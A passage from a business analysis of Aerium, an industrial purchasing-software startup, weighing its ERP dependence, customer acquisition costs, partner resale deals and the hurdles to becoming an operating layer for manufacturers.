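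Working across other companies' systems also makes Aerium dependent on those companies. An ERP vendor can charge for data access, slow it down or change the technical rules. Celonis, a German company whose software analyzes business processes, sued SAP in March 2025, alleging that SAP used its control of customers' ERP data to shut out competitors. Celonis is large enough to afford a lawsuit, but Aerium probably isn't. Aerium also depends on AI developers that set the price of the language models it uses and sell their own agents.

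Close work with customers is a more promising advantage. An engineer who spends a week in a purchasing department may discover a problem that SAP's developers would never hear about. If several metal-parts makers share that problem, Aerium can build a tool for it before anyone else notices the demand. A rival could then copy the tool quickly, but would take longer to learn how each supplier behaves. However, much of that knowledge helps only the customer it came from.

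AI coding tools help Aerium enter the market because they may let two founders build connections that would once have needed a team of ten. They also weaken its position afterwards, because Lumari's five employees have the same tools, as does any manufacturer with one capable programmer. As the software becomes easier to write, access to customers matters more.

That access is expensive. If each serious sales attempt costs $4,000 in time and travel, and one in ten succeeds, winning a customer costs $40,000, on top of the $50,000 installation in the earlier example. If Aerium earns $40,000 a year from that customer after running costs, it would need 27 months to recover its money instead of 15.

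A partner can make this easier. *Symx.ai spent years unlocking mining data* (Scott, 2026) describes a startup in Sudbury, Ontario, that began in 2008 as Symboticware and spent nearly 13 years building hardware to collect data from underground mining trucks. It now has 40 employees, and its technology runs at 24 sites. In October 2026 it announced that Yokohama Off-Highway Tires would resell the technology to its own customers. Symx.ai's chief executive expects the deal to add about 45 sites in less than a year, almost twice as many as the company has reached since 2008.

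Aerium could make a similar arrangement with consultants who install ERP systems. If a partner found the customers and kept 25% of the $60,000 fee, Aerium would have $25,000 a year left from each customer after running costs. It would recover the $50,000 installation in 24 months, three months sooner than if it found the customers itself. After that, it would earn $15,000 a year less from each customer, and the partner would control the relationship with the customer.

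Symx.ai is encouraging in another way, because it survived for years on its own revenue and government grants. But a company that sells unusual hardware to mines can take 13 years to grow. Aerium's competitors can release a similar product in a few months, and Maneva has raised about 15 times as much money as Aerium.

### From a handful of customers to an operating layer

The phrase "operating layer" is easy to claim. Siemens and Nvidia, Palantir and Symx.ai all say they are building an "operating system" for some part of industry. A more useful test is how much of a customer's business would stop if it turned the software off. For Aerium to pass that test, several things would have to happen, roughly in this order:

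1. A customer reports a measured improvement, renews at full price and lets Aerium use its name.
2. Engineers other than the founders install the software at several similar companies, and each installation takes less time.
3. Buyers, planners and salespeople at the same company all check delivery dates in Aerium before they look anywhere else.
4. Employees start entering decisions in Aerium first, and the software copies them to the ERP system.
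5. Suppliers and other software companies connect to Aerium because their customers ask them to.

The public evidence doesn't yet establish even the first of these.

The fourth change is the hardest. Until then, the ERP system holds the official record and people can work without Aerium, but afterwards an Aerium failure would stop purchasing. Software that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, which is tolerable for a tool that gives advice. At 99.9%, it is down for about nine hours, and even that could be too much if the failure comes on the day a buyer has to switch suppliers. The customer's auditors would also want proof of who changed each order, and SAP has spent decades meeting such demands.

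The fifth could give Aerium an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. If ten of its customers bought bushings from the same supplier, Aerium could use a delay to one customer's order to warn the other nine. Each new customer would make the service more useful to the rest. But the customers may be competing for those bushings, and they would have to let Aerium use their data this way.

Reaching the scale of the companies Trotman named would take a long time even if all this went well. Aerium would need 26,000 customers paying $60,000 a year each to match the value of Emerson's software contracts alone. Starting from five customers, it would have to double that number every year until about 2039. If each customer still took 5% of an engineer's time, Aerium would need 1,300 engineers to support them.

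To take over control systems as well, Aerium would have to build a separate business, with its own hardware or a partner that makes it, engineers who understand industrial safety, and customers willing to risk a shutdown. The "next evolution" doesn't have to include any of that. Aerium could become essential to purchasing and planning while Siemens keeps running the machines, and the two companies' software could exchange data.

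An established company might also buy Aerium long before it became essential to anyone. Siemens and Emerson acquired much of their software this way, and an ERP vendor could do the same. The founders and investors might profit from a sale, but customers who chose Aerium because it worked equally well with everyone's systems would then have to trust an owner that sells its own.
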